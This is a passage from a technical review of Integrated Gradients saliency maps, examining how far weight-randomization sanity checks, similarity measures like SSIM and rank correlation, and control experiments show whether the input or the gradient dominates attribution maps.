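- Another reviewer wasn't surprised by the resemblance, since neural networks do process edges and shapes. This reviewer wanted a correlation between the edges and the maps instead of a visual comparison.
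- The third pointed out that a network with one convolutional layer really is a combination of edge detection and pooling. If its explanation shows edges, the explanation may be correct.

The published paper includes SSIM and HOG scores for the edge detector, which partly meets the request for numbers. The third reviewer's objection is harder to answer. In the row of pixels above, the gradient changes at the edge because the network's response changes there. A map that shows this accurately describes the untrained network. It is misleading only if someone takes it as evidence of what the network learned in training.

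### Randomization tests from 2026

Two papers from 2026 repeated the weight-randomization test with IG among the methods, and they seem to disagree about how well it does.

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) ran the cascading test on three ImageNet classifiers: the convolutional networks VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, which splits an image into patches and combines information across them. It measured the similarity between maps using the rank correlation of their absolute values and histograms of oriented gradients (HOG). On the convolutional networks, the plain gradient ended up closest to zero similarity. On ResNet-50, IG was one of the two methods that best preserved their maps' original ranking. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network in proportion to each unit's contribution, was close behind, with correlations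 of about 0.25.

These results fit the idea that the input factor keeps the image in the map. LRP weights each pixel by its own value in the final step, much as IG multiplies by the input difference, while the plain gradient has no such factor. But correlations of about 0.25 are low, and they leave most of the pixel ranking unexplained by the image. If the gradients were pure noise and the image's brightness were spread evenly, the expected correlation between absolute maps would be 0.30. That figure is a Pearson correlation, so the comparison is rough, but a shared input difference alone could plausibly account for all the similarity.

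The same paper also measured whether the calculation behind a map had changed. It treats the backward pass, which traces a network's output back to its inputs, as a probability distribution over paths through the network. The distance between two such distributions is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they share no paths. For both the gradient and a version of LRP, the distance rose at the first randomized layer and then levelled off near its value for a completely random network. Some maps still remained similar, so two networks can produce similar maps through very different calculations. Across images, the distance and the similarity of the maps were almost unrelated, with rank correlations no larger than 0.19 in absolute value.

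Angelakis (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about IG in *qZACH-ViT*. The study used a small vision transformer with about 250,000 parameters, trained on seven collections of medical images with only 50 images per class. The test randomized all the weights at once and compared maps for 28 images, four from each collection. Each map had 196 scores, one per patch.

The study used four measures, including cosine similarity, which is 1 if two maps have the same proportions. Another is the overlap, the share of the top 10% of patches that two maps have in common, which is about 0.10 for unrelated maps. A third, the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, compares the maps as probability distributions and is 0 if they are identical.

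| Method | Cosine | Rank correlation | Top-10% overlap | JS divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 | 0.0890 |
| Grad-CAM, adapted to patches | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 | 0.0373 |
| Attention rollout | 0.861 | 0.158 | 0.259 | 0.0210 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 1.000 | −0.130 | 0.141 | 0.0000 |
| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 | 0.0002 |
| The network's built-in map | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 | 0.0102 |

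The two rollout methods follow the transformer's attention weights from layer to layer, while RISE hides random parts of the image and measures how the prediction changes.

IG changed the most by cosine similarity and JS divergence, but not by the other two measures. Four of the other five methods have a lower rank correlation, and only attention rollout has a higher overlap. The patches that IG ranked highest were more than twice as likely to recur as they would be by chance. The table therefore doesn't support Angelakis's claim that IG was the most clearly sensitive method on all four measures.

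The cosine of 0.628 is also less informative than it looks. Two maps without negative scores always have a positive cosine, and it is close to 1 if the scores within each map are nearly equal, as the paper warns. For two unrelated maps made of the absolute values of normal noise, the expected cosine is $2/\pi$, about 0.64. The much higher values for RISE and gradient attention rollout may be mainly due to how smooth their maps are.

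The two studies therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. A large part of the difference comes from comparing IG with different methods. Angelakis didn't test the plain gradient, which was the most sensitive method on the convolutional networks in *Playing the Network Backward*. IG can be more sensitive than a group of methods that produce smooth heatmaps and still be less sensitive than the gradient.

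The rank correlation still differs between the two cases. It is 0.086 for IG on the medical images and was higher on ResNet-50. The images may explain part of this gap, because if a scan has similar brightness in most patches, the input difference varies little between patches and can't do much to preserve their ranking. Combining pixels into patches also matters, because signed scores, unlike absolute scores, can cancel within a patch. The networks differ as well, and 28 images are too few to tell these explanations apart.

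Comparing the map with the input is a more direct way to look for the input's influence. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) did this for graph-based models of the Earth system, in which each output depends mainly on nearby locations. It correlated the IG maps of both trained and randomized models with the input data and found almost no similarity between the maps' spatial patterns and the input's. Gradient-times-input was about as sensitive to randomization as IG.

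The likely reason is that most locations are too far away to affect the output being explained. Their gradients are close to zero, so their scores are too, however large the input values are. Distance has the same effect in a randomized model, so the two maps share many near-zero scores even if nothing else about them is alike. *GNN-VIEW* used Pearson's correlation because these scores would have inflated Spearman's without indicating meaningful agreement. In these models, the architecture can make maps from trained and randomized models look alike even though neither looks like the input.

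## What do experiments that separate the two factors show?

Weight randomization alone can't show whether the input difference or the gradient makes the photograph visible in the attribution map. Other experiments separate the two factors more directly by replacing the gradient with noise, leaving out the multiplication, explaining a different class for the same image, or treating the input itself as an attribution map.

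### Replacing the gradient with noise

Adebayo and colleagues took photographs from ImageNet and multiplied each one, entry by entry, by two random vectors separately. The two products imitate gradient-times-input maps from networks with unrelated gradients. The team used both truncated normal and uniform noise, and compared the products with the same similarity measures as in the randomization test.

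The products remained similar even when the noise changed drastically, and the paper concludes that the input dominates the product. For real attribution methods, it says only that those approximating gradient-times-input "could conceivably mostly return the input" if the gradients look noisy, as they often do.

Adebayo and colleagues also increased the noise. This adds little if the noise is centred on zero and only its spread grows, because doubling the spread doubles every score in both products and leaves their correlation unchanged. With such noise, the signed correlation should be near zero, so the similarity must lie in the size of the scores and in the visible structure.

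The experiment shows that a shared image is enough to make two maps look alike, but not how much a trained gradient would add.

It also changes only one of the two factors. The reverse experiment would keep the gradient and change the image. The table below shows the results predicted by the noise model used earlier, as Pearson correlations between the two maps. The new image is unrelated to the old one but has the same distribution of brightness.

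| Picture | Same image, new gradient: signed | Same image, new gradient: absolute | New image, same gradient: signed | New image, same gradient: absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| 80% black, the rest equally bright | 0 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.08 |

When brightness is spread evenly, two maps are more similar if they share a gradient than if they share an image, even ignoring signs. For the mostly black image, the absolute maps depend far more on the image, while the signed maps still depend more on the gradient. If we changed only the gradient, we would find similar absolute maps in both cases and could not tell the two cases apart.

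A viewer would probably still notice the image first, because pixel-level noise blurs away.

### Removing the multiplier from an image classifier

Adebayo and colleagues suspected that multiplying by the input difference kept the image visible in IG maps, but Kokhlikyan and colleagues point out that this effect was never measured. Kokhlikyan and colleagues ran the cascading test on an Inception network, using ten random draws of the weights for each layer. They compared the usual IG product with the averaged gradient alone. Both versions use the same path and gradients, so they differ only in the multiplier.

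The image remains visible in the maps when the multiplier is included, but without it the maps look random from about the third randomized layer onward. The multiplier also almost doubles the SSIM between the original and randomized maps.

This is the most direct evidence that the input difference keeps the image visible. But the averaged gradients still have about half the SSIM of the full product, and the input difference can't explain that half. Some of it may come from image structure in the gradients, and some from the way SSIM scores noisy maps.

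The signed rank correlation, by contrast, falls to about zero for both versions as soon as the last layer has random weights, and it stays there. We would expect this with a black baseline, since the signs then come from the gradient alone.

The main results come from a single input, but Kokhlikyan and colleagues found the same pattern when they averaged SSIM and two other measures over ten inputs. Ten images are enough to show that the first result wasn't a fluke, but too few to estimate the effect's typical size. They also removed the multiplier from DeepLift and Gradient SHAP, two related attribution methods, and the resulting maps were sensitive to randomization too.

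*Playing the Network Backward* offers a rougher comparison between IG and the plain gradient. The plain gradient was among the methods with similarity closest to zero on both the vision transformer and the convolutional networks. But IG also averages gradients along a path, so the multiplier may not explain the whole difference between the two methods.

Kokhlikyan and colleagues also compared MNIST networks trained on correct labels with networks trained on shuffled ones. The full IG maps still showed the digit after training on shuffled labels. The averaged gradients showed almost no structure from the input and looked random, with or without SmoothGrad's averaging over noisy copies of the input. This is partly because, without the multiplier, the black background keeps its gradients, which describe how the output would respond if those pixels became brighter. These gradients carry information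 about the network but hide the digit.

### Why the infidelity scores aren't comparable

Kokhlikyan and colleagues also report infidelity, which measures how badly attribution scores predict the change in the network's output when the input is changed. It is the squared error of that prediction, so lower is better. For the original Inception network, infidelity averages 2.84 with the multiplier and 0.0001 without it.

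These numbers come from different tests, so the large gap between them doesn't establish that IG is more accurate without the multiplier. The study tested the averaged gradient with small random changes to the input, and full IG with the entire difference between the input and the baseline. A small change usually moves the output only slightly, so even a poor prediction of that movement has a small squared error.

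If the integral is exact, completeness makes the change predicted by full IG equal the actual change for any network, trained or random. The infidelity of full IG therefore measures numerical error here, so it can't show whether the map depends on what the network learned.

The randomization test results fit this reading. Infidelity with the multiplier fell from 2.84 to 0.06 when only the last layer was random, and it rose to about 12.7 million after randomization reached the Mixed_6 block. Kokhlikyan and colleagues attribute such increases to noisier gradients, which make the integral harder to approximate. Replacing the network's ReLUs with a smoother function lowered infidelity considerably.

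### Removing the multiplier from a text classifier

For text, Kokhlikyan and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to classify sentences from film reviews, such as "it is such a fantastic movie", as positive or negative. IG scores changed as soon as the classifier layer on top of BERT had random weights. Their median cosine similarity with the original scores was near zero, both with and without the multiplier, and the results were much the same for ten examples as for one.

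The explanation lies in how one gets from an embedding to a score for a word. IG gives a separate score to every number in the embedding of a token (a word or part of a word), and the study adds these scores up because the individual numbers mean nothing to a reader. For token $t$, the two versions are

$$\text{full IG: } \sum_k (x_{tk} - x'_{tk})\,\bar g_{tk}, \qquad \text{without the multiplier: } \sum_k \bar g_{tk},$$

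where $k$ runs over the numbers in the embedding and $\bar g$ is the averaged gradient. Kokhlikyan and colleagues argue that the multipliers vary little and that positive and negative terms tend to cancel in the sum. Embeddings also lack the outlines that make a photograph recognizable.

The noise model supports this argument. If the gradients are independent normal noise, a token's full IG score is also normal, with a standard deviation proportional to the length of the token's embedding difference, so the input can affect the typical size of a score only through that length. If the lengths vary by about 10% from token to token, the expected correlation between two absolute maps is 0.02, compared with 0.30 for an image with evenly spread brightness. The study doesn't report how much the lengths vary in BERT.

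Kokhlikyan and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are more sensitive to randomization for text than for images. Their evidence is weaker than it looks, because they used different measures for the two. The saliency maps for images were similar according to SSIM, which doesn't apply to text. Images and text gave similar results on the one measure that the experiments share, signed rank correlation, whose median was near zero for both.

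The difference may also come from summing the scores rather than from the type of data. Signed scores summed over large patches of a photograph would cancel in much the same way. A fairer comparison would sum the scores for both images and text, or for neither.

Rank correlations are also noisier for short sentences. The rank correlation between two unrelated sets of eight scores has a standard deviation of 0.38, so values of 0.4 or −0.4 can easily arise by chance. This is probably why the correlations varied more for text than for images.

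No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated this comparison on a newer language model, so the evidence for text still comes from one fine-tuned BERT classifier and a few sentences.

### Explaining different classes for the same image

We can also compute maps of the same image for several classes without changing the weights. The input difference is the same in every map, so any difference between the maps must come from the gradient. Unlike the noise experiment, this comparison uses the gradients of a trained network.

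The similarities are harder to interpret. In most classifiers, the output for class $\ell$ is a weighted sum of the same hidden units $h_j$, so its gradient for pixel $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial F_\ell}{\partial x_i} = \sum_j w_{\ell j}\,\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}.$$

Only the weights $w_{\ell j}$ differ between classes. If a pixel has little effect on any of the hidden units, it gets a small score for every class, however bright it is. Two maps can therefore look alike because they come from the same image or because they share most of a network.

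Gupta and Arora compared maps of a handwritten 3 across classes. The 3 stayed visible in every map, but its colours changed with the class. This change shows that multiplying by the input difference didn't erase what the network had learned about each digit.

The maps also shared features that the input alone doesn't explain. Many pixels that people would consider irrelevant had positive scores in every map, and many relevant pixels had positive scores in more than one. Gupta and Arora saw the same on ImageNet and called such features incidental. To filter them out, they proposed a rule that makes the classes compete for each pixel.

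### How competition removes pixels

The rule keeps a pixel in the map for the chosen class if the pixel's score for that class is positive and higher than its score for every other class, or negative and lower than its score for every other class. Otherwise, the rule sets the pixel's score to zero.

Suppose a pixel scores 0.6 for the digit 3, 0.9 for 5 and −0.2 for 7, and these are the only classes. The map for 3 leaves out the pixel because its score for 5 is higher. The maps for 5 and 7 both include it, and in the map for 7 it counts as evidence against the class.

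If the pixel were half as bright and the gradients stayed the same, all three scores would halve and the pixel would stay in the same two maps. As long as a pixel's value isn't zero, then, only the gradients determine whether it is kept. The input still affects the size of the remaining scores.

This explains what happens in a random network. Gupta and Arora argue that each of $k$ classes is equally likely to give a pixel the highest score, so the chosen class keeps it with a probability of about $1/k$. The full rule also keeps the lowest negative scores. If the gradients for different classes are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the probability is

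$$\frac{2}{k}\left(1 - \frac{1}{2^k}\right),$$

which is close to $2/k$. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, about one pixel in 500 would survive and the map would be almost blank. With the ten digits of MNIST, about one in five would survive, so the effect should be much weaker.

Gupta and Arora tested the rule on VGG-19, a deep image classifier trained on ImageNet. Randomizing the weights of any single layer, even just the output layer, left the competitive map almost blank. Ordinary gradient-times-input maps showed the bird in the test photograph whichever layer they randomized. Competition also removed much of the bird from layer-wise relevance propagation maps on VGG-16. In an MNIST network trained on shuffled labels, competition removed the outline of the 3 that gradient-times-input still showed.

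### Why the maps of trained networks survive

If trained gradients were noise, competition would also erase the maps of trained networks. Gupta and Arora give two reasons why it doesn't.

One reason is that completeness links the gradient to the image. For a randomly selected image on VGG-19, the sum of the gradient-times-input scores rose roughly in line with the output, even though the method satisfies completeness only approximately on that network because it has biases. Gupta and Arora report that an accurate network's output for the predicted class is often two to four times as high as for the others. The predicted class's scores then have a larger total, which helps that class win pixels.

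The other reason is that each class has high scores on relatively few pixels. If each class has them on a fifth of the pixels, and these are unrelated between classes, two classes overlap on only 4% of the image. Most of the pixels that matter for the predicted class then don't score highly for the other class.

Gupta and Arora also simulated two classes that share half of their important features. After competition, the shared and unshared features both still contributed substantially to the predicted class's total. The simulation used random vectors with a built-in correlation, so it shows that the explanation is possible but doesn't establish that trained networks behave this way.

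Gupta and Arora's experiments show that the gradient contains information about the class that the input can't provide, but not how much of an ordinary map's appearance comes from that information. They judged the maps by eye, and a rule that deletes nearly everything in a random network will pass the randomization test even if it chooses poorly which pixels to keep in a trained network. They also call for tests that disrupt the network less.

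All of these results concern gradient-times-input. For ReLU networks without biases, IG with a zero baseline gives identical maps. For other networks the maps can differ, because averaging the gradient along the path may change which class has the largest gradient at a pixel.

### Using the image itself as a control

If the input difference dominates an IG map, using the input alone as the map should give similar results. *XAI-TRIS (2023)*, a benchmark of attribution methods for images, allows this comparison because it tested the rectified test image as an importance map alongside sixteen methods, including IG with a zero baseline. It also tested edge filters that ignore the model.

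Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, used the same kind of control in an experiment that varied the image and the network's training separately. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 4,800 photographs of each. In one training set, 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs had a translucent watermark, so the watermark was a useful clue. In a second, half the photographs of each animal had it, and in a third, none did.

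The networks trained with the watermark as a clue relied on it. Their AUROC, the probability that a network ranks a random dog above a random cat, was 0.92 on similar test images but fell to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common in both classes. A good explanation should help a user discover that the networks rely on the watermark.

Clark and colleagues then computed maps of the same test images with and without the watermark. They took absolute values, averaged the colour channels, and divided the average score in the watermarked area by the average for the whole image. This ratio was about 1 without a watermark and about 2 with one, whichever training set the network was trained on.

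The table shows how much of the variation in the ratio each factor explains. It includes Deconvolution, a method that traces the output back through the network without multiplying by the input.

| Factor | IG | Deconvolution | Image alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the test image has a watermark | 64% | 45% | 51% |
| Which of the three training sets the network saw | 11% | 31% | 0% |
| Whether the watermark was a clue or equally common in both classes | 2% | 2% | 0% |

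The 2% is the most worrying figure for anyone who wants to use IG to find such shortcuts, because the ratio barely separated two groups of networks that used the watermark very differently. The same is true of Deconvolution, so the multiplier can't be the only reason.

Adding a watermark changes the pixel values, but it also changes which units are active and therefore the gradients, so the 64% is not the input difference's share of the map. The percentage also depends on the watermark's strength, since a fainter one would presumably explain less of the variation.

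There are two other reasons for caution. Taking absolute values removed the signs, which might have shown that the watermark counted towards "dog" in one group of networks but not in the other. And even when the watermark carries no information about the class, a network may need to detect it to correct for its effect on the animal underneath. High scores on the watermark could then accurately describe what the network does.

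### Reversing the colour code

Clark and colleagues then separated brightness from edges by reversing the colour code, so that 0 stood for the brightest value and 1 for the darkest, and repeating the experiment. The pictures contained the same information and the networks were about as accurate as before. But the watermark, which brightens the image, now lowered the pixel values, so with a zero baseline it made the input difference smaller.

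IG's scores in the watermarked area now fell when the watermark was present, both for networks that had learned to use it as a clue and for those that had seen it equally often in both classes. The watermark's edges were as sharp as before, so an edge detector still gave the area a higher score. If edges had determined the IG scores, those scores should have risen under both codes. For these networks, the input difference seems to have determined whether the watermark raised or lowered the scores.

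Under the ordinary code, the watermark had received the highest scores of all in networks trained without watermarks. Its scores in these networks did not visibly shift in either direction, possibly because the unfamiliar pattern produced larger gradients that made up for the smaller input difference. Deconvolution's scores still rose in all three groups, so its response to the watermark can't have come from multiplying by the pixel values.

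A separate experiment used 15,000 pictures of animals and 15,000 of vehicles, and encoded each pixel by hue, lightness and saturation. Brightening an image raised the lightness channel's share of the IG scores and darkening it lowered that share, whether or not lightness had helped predict the class during training.

### When the input is a poor substitute for the map

A control map made from the input difference is independent of the model only if the baseline is too. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (Morasso, Dolci and colleagues, 2025) places the baseline at a nearby point on the decision boundary, where the network gives two classes equal probability. The network determines where that boundary lies, so the input difference also depends on the network.

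One paper recommends plotting and analysing the input difference and the averaged gradient separately, because the sign of their product alone can be ambiguous. In its simulated brain images, the input difference from the boundary baseline represented the problem more faithfully than the difference from a random baseline. These experiments use only synthetic data, but they show that an informative input difference is not necessarily a flaw.

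With an ordinary baseline, the input can also be a poor guide to what the model uses. The weather model in *GNN-VIEW* takes 166 fields, such as temperature or humidity at a given height and time. The baseline is each field's climatological mean, and the inputs are scaled so that zero is the average in the training data, so the size of an input is essentially the size of its input difference.

The IG maps had almost no spatial similarity to the input, but fields with large values tended to have larger shares of the total score. To test whether IG was merely picking out large inputs, *GNN-VIEW* removed one field at a time by setting it to its average and recorded how much the forecast changed. IG's ranking of the fields matched these changes better than a ranking by input size. The result held for 50 randomly chosen predictions and for the 50 with the largest errors, subject to a limit on how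 many could come from one type of variable.

This is strong evidence against input dominance in that model. The input probably doesn't dominate because the model's gradients vary greatly from place to place, while the scaled inputs have broadly similar ranges. The test suits IG particularly well, because removing a field moves it to nearly the same baseline that IG uses, but the ranking by input size also measures distance from that baseline and still did worse.

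## How much of the similarity is produced by the test itself?

Adebayo and colleagues first published their randomization results in a workshop paper, where they claimed that explanation methods lack sensitivity to a network's parameters. Sundararajan and Taly, two of the three researchers who introduced IG, replied in 2018 that the similarity between the maps came from how Adebayo and colleagues had compared them. Other researchers later objected to the similarity measures, the order in which the test randomizes the layers, and the images it uses.

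The objections bear on both the claim that IG maps ignore the model and the claim that the input difference dominates them. Showing that IG depends on the weights doesn't settle the second claim, because a map can depend strongly on the model and still get most of its visible pattern from the photograph.

### Absolute values and black pixels

Sundararajan and Taly ran the cascading test on an MNIST network and averaged the rank correlations over 50 randomly chosen images. The result depended on which scores they compared.

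| Scores | Pixels included | Rank correlation after randomization |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | All | Close to 1 |
| Absolute | Only those that aren't black | About 0.4 |
| Signed | All | 0 |

Black pixels, which make up about four-fifths of a typical MNIST image, account for the gap between 1 and 0.4. They score zero in both absolute maps, so they tie for the lowest rank in each. The two maps therefore agree on most of the ranking, regardless of how the networks process the digit.

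Sundararajan and Taly took pairs of unrelated random vectors, each with 784 positive entries, the number of pixels in an MNIST image. When they set the same half of the entries to zero in both vectors, the rank correlation between them rose above 0.8.

A short calculation gives the size of the effect. Let $p$ be the share of pixels that score zero in both maps, and $r$ the rank correlation among the remaining pixels. If ranks run from 0 to 1, the zeros all have rank $p/2$ and the other pixels have an average rank of $(1+p)/2$. The correlation over all pixels is then

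$$\rho = \frac{3p + r(1-p)^2}{3p + (1-p)^2}.$$

If half the pixels are zero in both maps and the rest are unrelated, the calculated rank correlation is 0.86, in line with the simulation. If 80% are zero, it is 0.984 when the maps rank the digit's pixels in unrelated orders and 1 when they rank them identically. A correlation close to 1 on MNIST is therefore almost no evidence that the maps agree on the digit's pixels.

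Keeping the signs solves this problem because the black pixels then rank between the negative and positive scores and no longer create agreement. That is why the signed correlation fell to zero even though Sundararajan and Taly left the black pixels in.

The objection is a good answer to the claim that IG ignores the model, but a weaker one to the claim that the input dominates, because the black pixels score zero as a result of their zero input difference. This kind of dominance follows from the choice of baseline, however, and matters much less for photographs with few black pixels.

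### The correlation of 0.4 that remains

The middle row of the table, which leaves out the black pixels, is the most informative. Even without those pixels, the correlation doesn't fall to zero. It drops sharply when the output layer is randomized, then stays at about 0.4 as the randomization continues down to the first layer.

Sundararajan and Taly argue that this happens because randomizing the output layer makes the gradients effectively random, but IG still multiplies them by the same image. To check this, they multiplied images by random vectors, which gave the rank correlation of 0.424 mentioned earlier (99% confidence interval 0.413 to 0.437). The trained and randomized networks converged to about the same value.

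This is a partial concession to the criticism. According to the reply's abstract, the maps of trained and random networks are uncorrelated once the analysis accounts for signs and zero pixels, but that is true only for signed scores. The sizes of the scores stay correlated because of the input difference.

The noise model used earlier gives a rough estimate of how much the input difference contributes. For an image whose brightness is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the expected rank correlation between two absolute maps with unrelated gradients is 0.41, and the input difference accounts for 45% of the variance of the log scores. Handwritten strokes have a different distribution of brightness, so the comparison is only approximate. Still, a correlation of 0.42 suggests that the input difference explains a substantial part of the variation in attribution size among the digit's pixels, perhaps a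 little under half.

### What rescaled pictures hide

Sundararajan and Taly also redrew the maps with positive and negative scores in separate colour channels. In these pictures, the trained network's scores seemed to cover whole strokes of a digit, while the randomized networks' scores looked disjointed.

The number below each picture is the sum of its raw scores. By completeness, this sum falls with the network's output for the correct digit, and it approached zero as more layers were randomized. The pictures can't show this because each one is rescaled so that its lowest score becomes 0 and its highest 255, which makes a map with tiny scores look as vivid as a map with large ones.

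The collapse shows that the scores depend on the model, but the size of the collapse depends on how the experimenter draws the random weights. The workshop paper drew them from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of only 0.01, which is small enough to shrink the signal from layer to layer. Larger random weights could produce a large sum, positive or negative.

The sum also provides no evidence against input dominance. If every averaged gradient were 100 times smaller, the total would be too, so each pixel would keep its share and the rescaled picture would look the same.

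Sundararajan and Taly's reply covers only IG on MNIST, and they write that "we do not show that local explanation methods are trustworthy". They also agree that how attributions are displayed matters, since people look at the pictures rather than the numbers.

### How SSIM can be high for unrelated maps

For photographs, the evidence of similarity relies heavily on SSIM. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, use this formula for a patch of two maps $A$ and $B$:

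$$\underbrace{\frac{\epsilon_1 + 2\,m_A m_B}{\epsilon_1 + m_A^2 + m_B^2}}_{\text{similarity of the means}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\epsilon_2 + 2\,q}{\epsilon_2 + v_A + v_B}}_{\text{similarity of the pattern}}$$

Here $m$ is a map's mean score in the patch, $v$ is its variance, and $q$ is the covariance between the two maps. The constants $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$, which depend on the range of possible values, keep the fractions stable when the other terms are close to zero.

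In a nearly empty patch, however, the constants make up most of the numerator and denominator of both fractions, so both are close to 1. The patch then counts as an almost perfect match even if the faint scores in the two maps are unrelated. The table shows the second fraction for unrelated scores with equal variance and $\epsilon_2 = 0.0009$, a common setting for maps that range from 0 to 1.

| Standard deviation of the scores in the patch | Second fraction for unrelated maps |
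|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.82 |
| 0.03 | 0.33 |
| 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.20 | 0.01 |

This makes the result sensitive to how the maps are scaled. Suppose two unrelated maps consist of noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the largest score in each is 5. Dividing by the largest score reduces the standard deviation to 0.20, and the maps look unrelated. If each map also contains a single pixel with a score of 100, the same division reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.01, and nearly every patch looks like a match.

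Adebayo and colleagues scaled their maps by extreme values. Binder and colleagues object that the maximum varies a lot from one map to another and, if the scores are normally distributed, keeps growing with the number of pixels. They instead divide each map by the square root of its average squared score. Rank correlation avoids this problem because rescaling a map doesn't change the order of its pixels.

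The constants also affect the comparison by Kokhlikyan and colleagues, in which multiplying by the input difference almost doubled the SSIM between the original and randomized maps. They took the increase as a sign of how much structural information the input difference carries. Some of the increase may come from dark areas of the photograph, where the multiplication makes the scores faint in both maps and the constants make SSIM count the faint patches as matches. The input difference would still be the cause of the increase, but the SSIM values don't measure how much of the map it accounts for. The constants may also explain part of the similarity that remained without the multiplier.

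### Why pure noise does well on the test

SSIM can also be low for useless maps. Binder and colleagues prove that if the means and variances of the scores in a patch are fixed and the covariance between the two maps can't be negative, the expected absolute SSIM is lowest when the covariance is zero. This is because the covariance appears only in the numerator of the second fraction in the SSIM formula. A method that ignored the network and returned fresh random numbers for every pixel would have zero covariance, so it would do as well as possible on the test.

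They prove the same result for rank correlation, whose lowest value under the corresponding condition is zero. The result also holds for the mean squared difference between maps, where a larger value means less similarity. If each map has an average squared score of 1 and its positive and negative scores balance, unrelated noise gives a mean squared difference of 2. In experiments on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, Binder and colleagues found values close to 2 for both the plain gradient and IG after randomization.

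This result extends the reply by Sundararajan and Taly to large photographs: when the comparison takes signs into account, little similarity remains between the IG maps of trained and randomized networks. (With absolute values, whose mean is positive, unrelated noise would give a value well below 2.) But the result also shows the limits of that reply, because two maps of unrelated noise have a signed correlation of zero as well. The loss of signed correlation therefore can't show that the trained network's map was informative.

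Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can't separate the effect of randomizing the model from the amount of noise in the method. Gradients in deep ReLU networks often resemble noise, which helps the plain gradient, gradient-times-input and, to a lesser degree, IG in this test. The objection therefore weakens the case for these methods but not the case for input dominance, since the image would be the most recognizable thing in a map made by multiplying it by a noisy gradient.

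### What remains after the top layers are random

Cascading randomization starts at the output, so in the early stages the lower layers still have their trained weights. Binder and colleagues write such a network as $g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the trained lower layers and $g$ is the randomized upper ones. If changing a pixel doesn't change $\phi(x)$, it can't change the output either, whatever weights $g$ has. An accurate attribution method should give that pixel a score near zero before and after randomization.

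To illustrate this, they kept the layers of VGG-16 up to layer 12, randomized the rest with five different seeds, and computed LRP maps. The outline of a fish, the contours of fingers, a flagstick and a ball stayed visible in the maps, while a lake, skin and grass stayed unimportant. These uniform areas already had little influence on the activations at layer 12.

Strong features tend to survive too. Suppose one group of activations in a layer is at least $K$ times as large as another group, and the next unit combines them with random normal weights. If the large group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the small group's contribution exceeds it is at most

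$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(K\sqrt{\frac{n_L}{n_S}}\right),$$

where $n_L$ and $n_S$ are the numbers of large and small activations. For $K = 10$ and groups of equal size, the probability is about 3%. If there are 100 small activations for every large one, it rises to 25%.

Large activations thus usually keep their influence on a randomized unit. Binder and colleagues prove that scores from gradient-times-input, a version of LRP, and Shapley values (a game-theory method for dividing credit) follow this pattern. Their proofs concern a single unit. For whole networks, they rely on examples such as the maps of VGG-16.

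Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged, preserve even more. Residual networks such as ResNet-34 use them throughout. When Binder and colleagues randomized one convolutional layer near the output of ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the original scores on the three images they show. The LRP map also stayed largely the same, because most of it came through the skip connection. If part of the output doesn't depend on the randomized weights, any method that explains a sum by adding the explanations of its parts, as IG does, has to preserve that part of the map.

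The maps may be similar because some layers are still trained, which is a serious objection to the claim that similar maps don't depend on the model. It also makes partly randomized networks poor evidence that the input difference dominates, since some of the similarity may come from the gradient.

Two results limit this objection for IG. Kokhlikyan and colleagues compared IG with and without the multiplier on the same partly randomized networks, so the remaining trained layers can't explain the difference between the two versions. In Sundararajan and Taly's MNIST experiment, randomizing only the output layer lowered the absolute correlation on the non-black pixels to roughly the level of image times noise. If features from the trained layers below had strongly shaped the IG maps, the correlation should have stayed above that level. Trained layers may well have a larger effect in deep networks,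 where more of them remain at that stage, but they can't explain any similarity that is left once every layer is random.

### Changing the image instead of the weights

We can check whether the randomization test identifies good explanations by comparing it with a test that doesn't change the network. Binder and colleagues used occlusion, which hides parts of the image and measures how the prediction changes. If an attribution map gives its highest scores to the regions that matter most, hiding those regions should lower the network's confidence quickly.

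They ran this test on the first 1,000 images of the ImageNet validation set with trained ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0 networks. For each map, they found the 30 square regions with the highest average score and replaced them one after another with the same regions from a blurred copy of the image. The squares were 8 or 15 pixels wide. Blurring removes texture but keeps the colours, so the altered images look less artificial than images with patches of random colour.

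Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better than the plain gradient, gradient-times-input and IG on one test. But Guided Backpropagation did much worse than those three methods on the other, which randomizes the model's weights. The two tests therefore rank the methods very differently.

Noise in the gradients is a more likely cause of IG's poor result than the input difference, because the plain gradient isn't multiplied by the input difference and also did poorly. The test averages scores over a square region, which favours methods whose neighbouring scores agree, since noisy scores with mixed signs partly cancel.

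Blurring may also favour maps that follow edges. It barely changes a uniform patch of sky but removes much of the detail from a patch full of edges. A map that simply marked the edges might therefore do well even if it contained little information about the network. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that occlusion produces partly implausible images and that other ways of altering an image would give different results. Several of them also helped to develop LRP, one of the higher-scoring methods.

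They accept the principle behind the randomization test, that changing a model's parameters should change its behaviour and therefore its explanations. They conclude that the similarity score can show whether randomization affects the maps, but can't rank two methods that both pass. A method that scores second best on the test may give the better explanations.

### When the digit is the right answer for any network

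A map can also stay the same because the image contains little else to highlight. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an MNIST image contains a single digit on an empty background. A random network may respond mainly to the digit, and a trained network has to use it, so correct explanations of the two networks could look alike. ImageNet has a milder version of the problem, since many of its photographs show one object near the centre.

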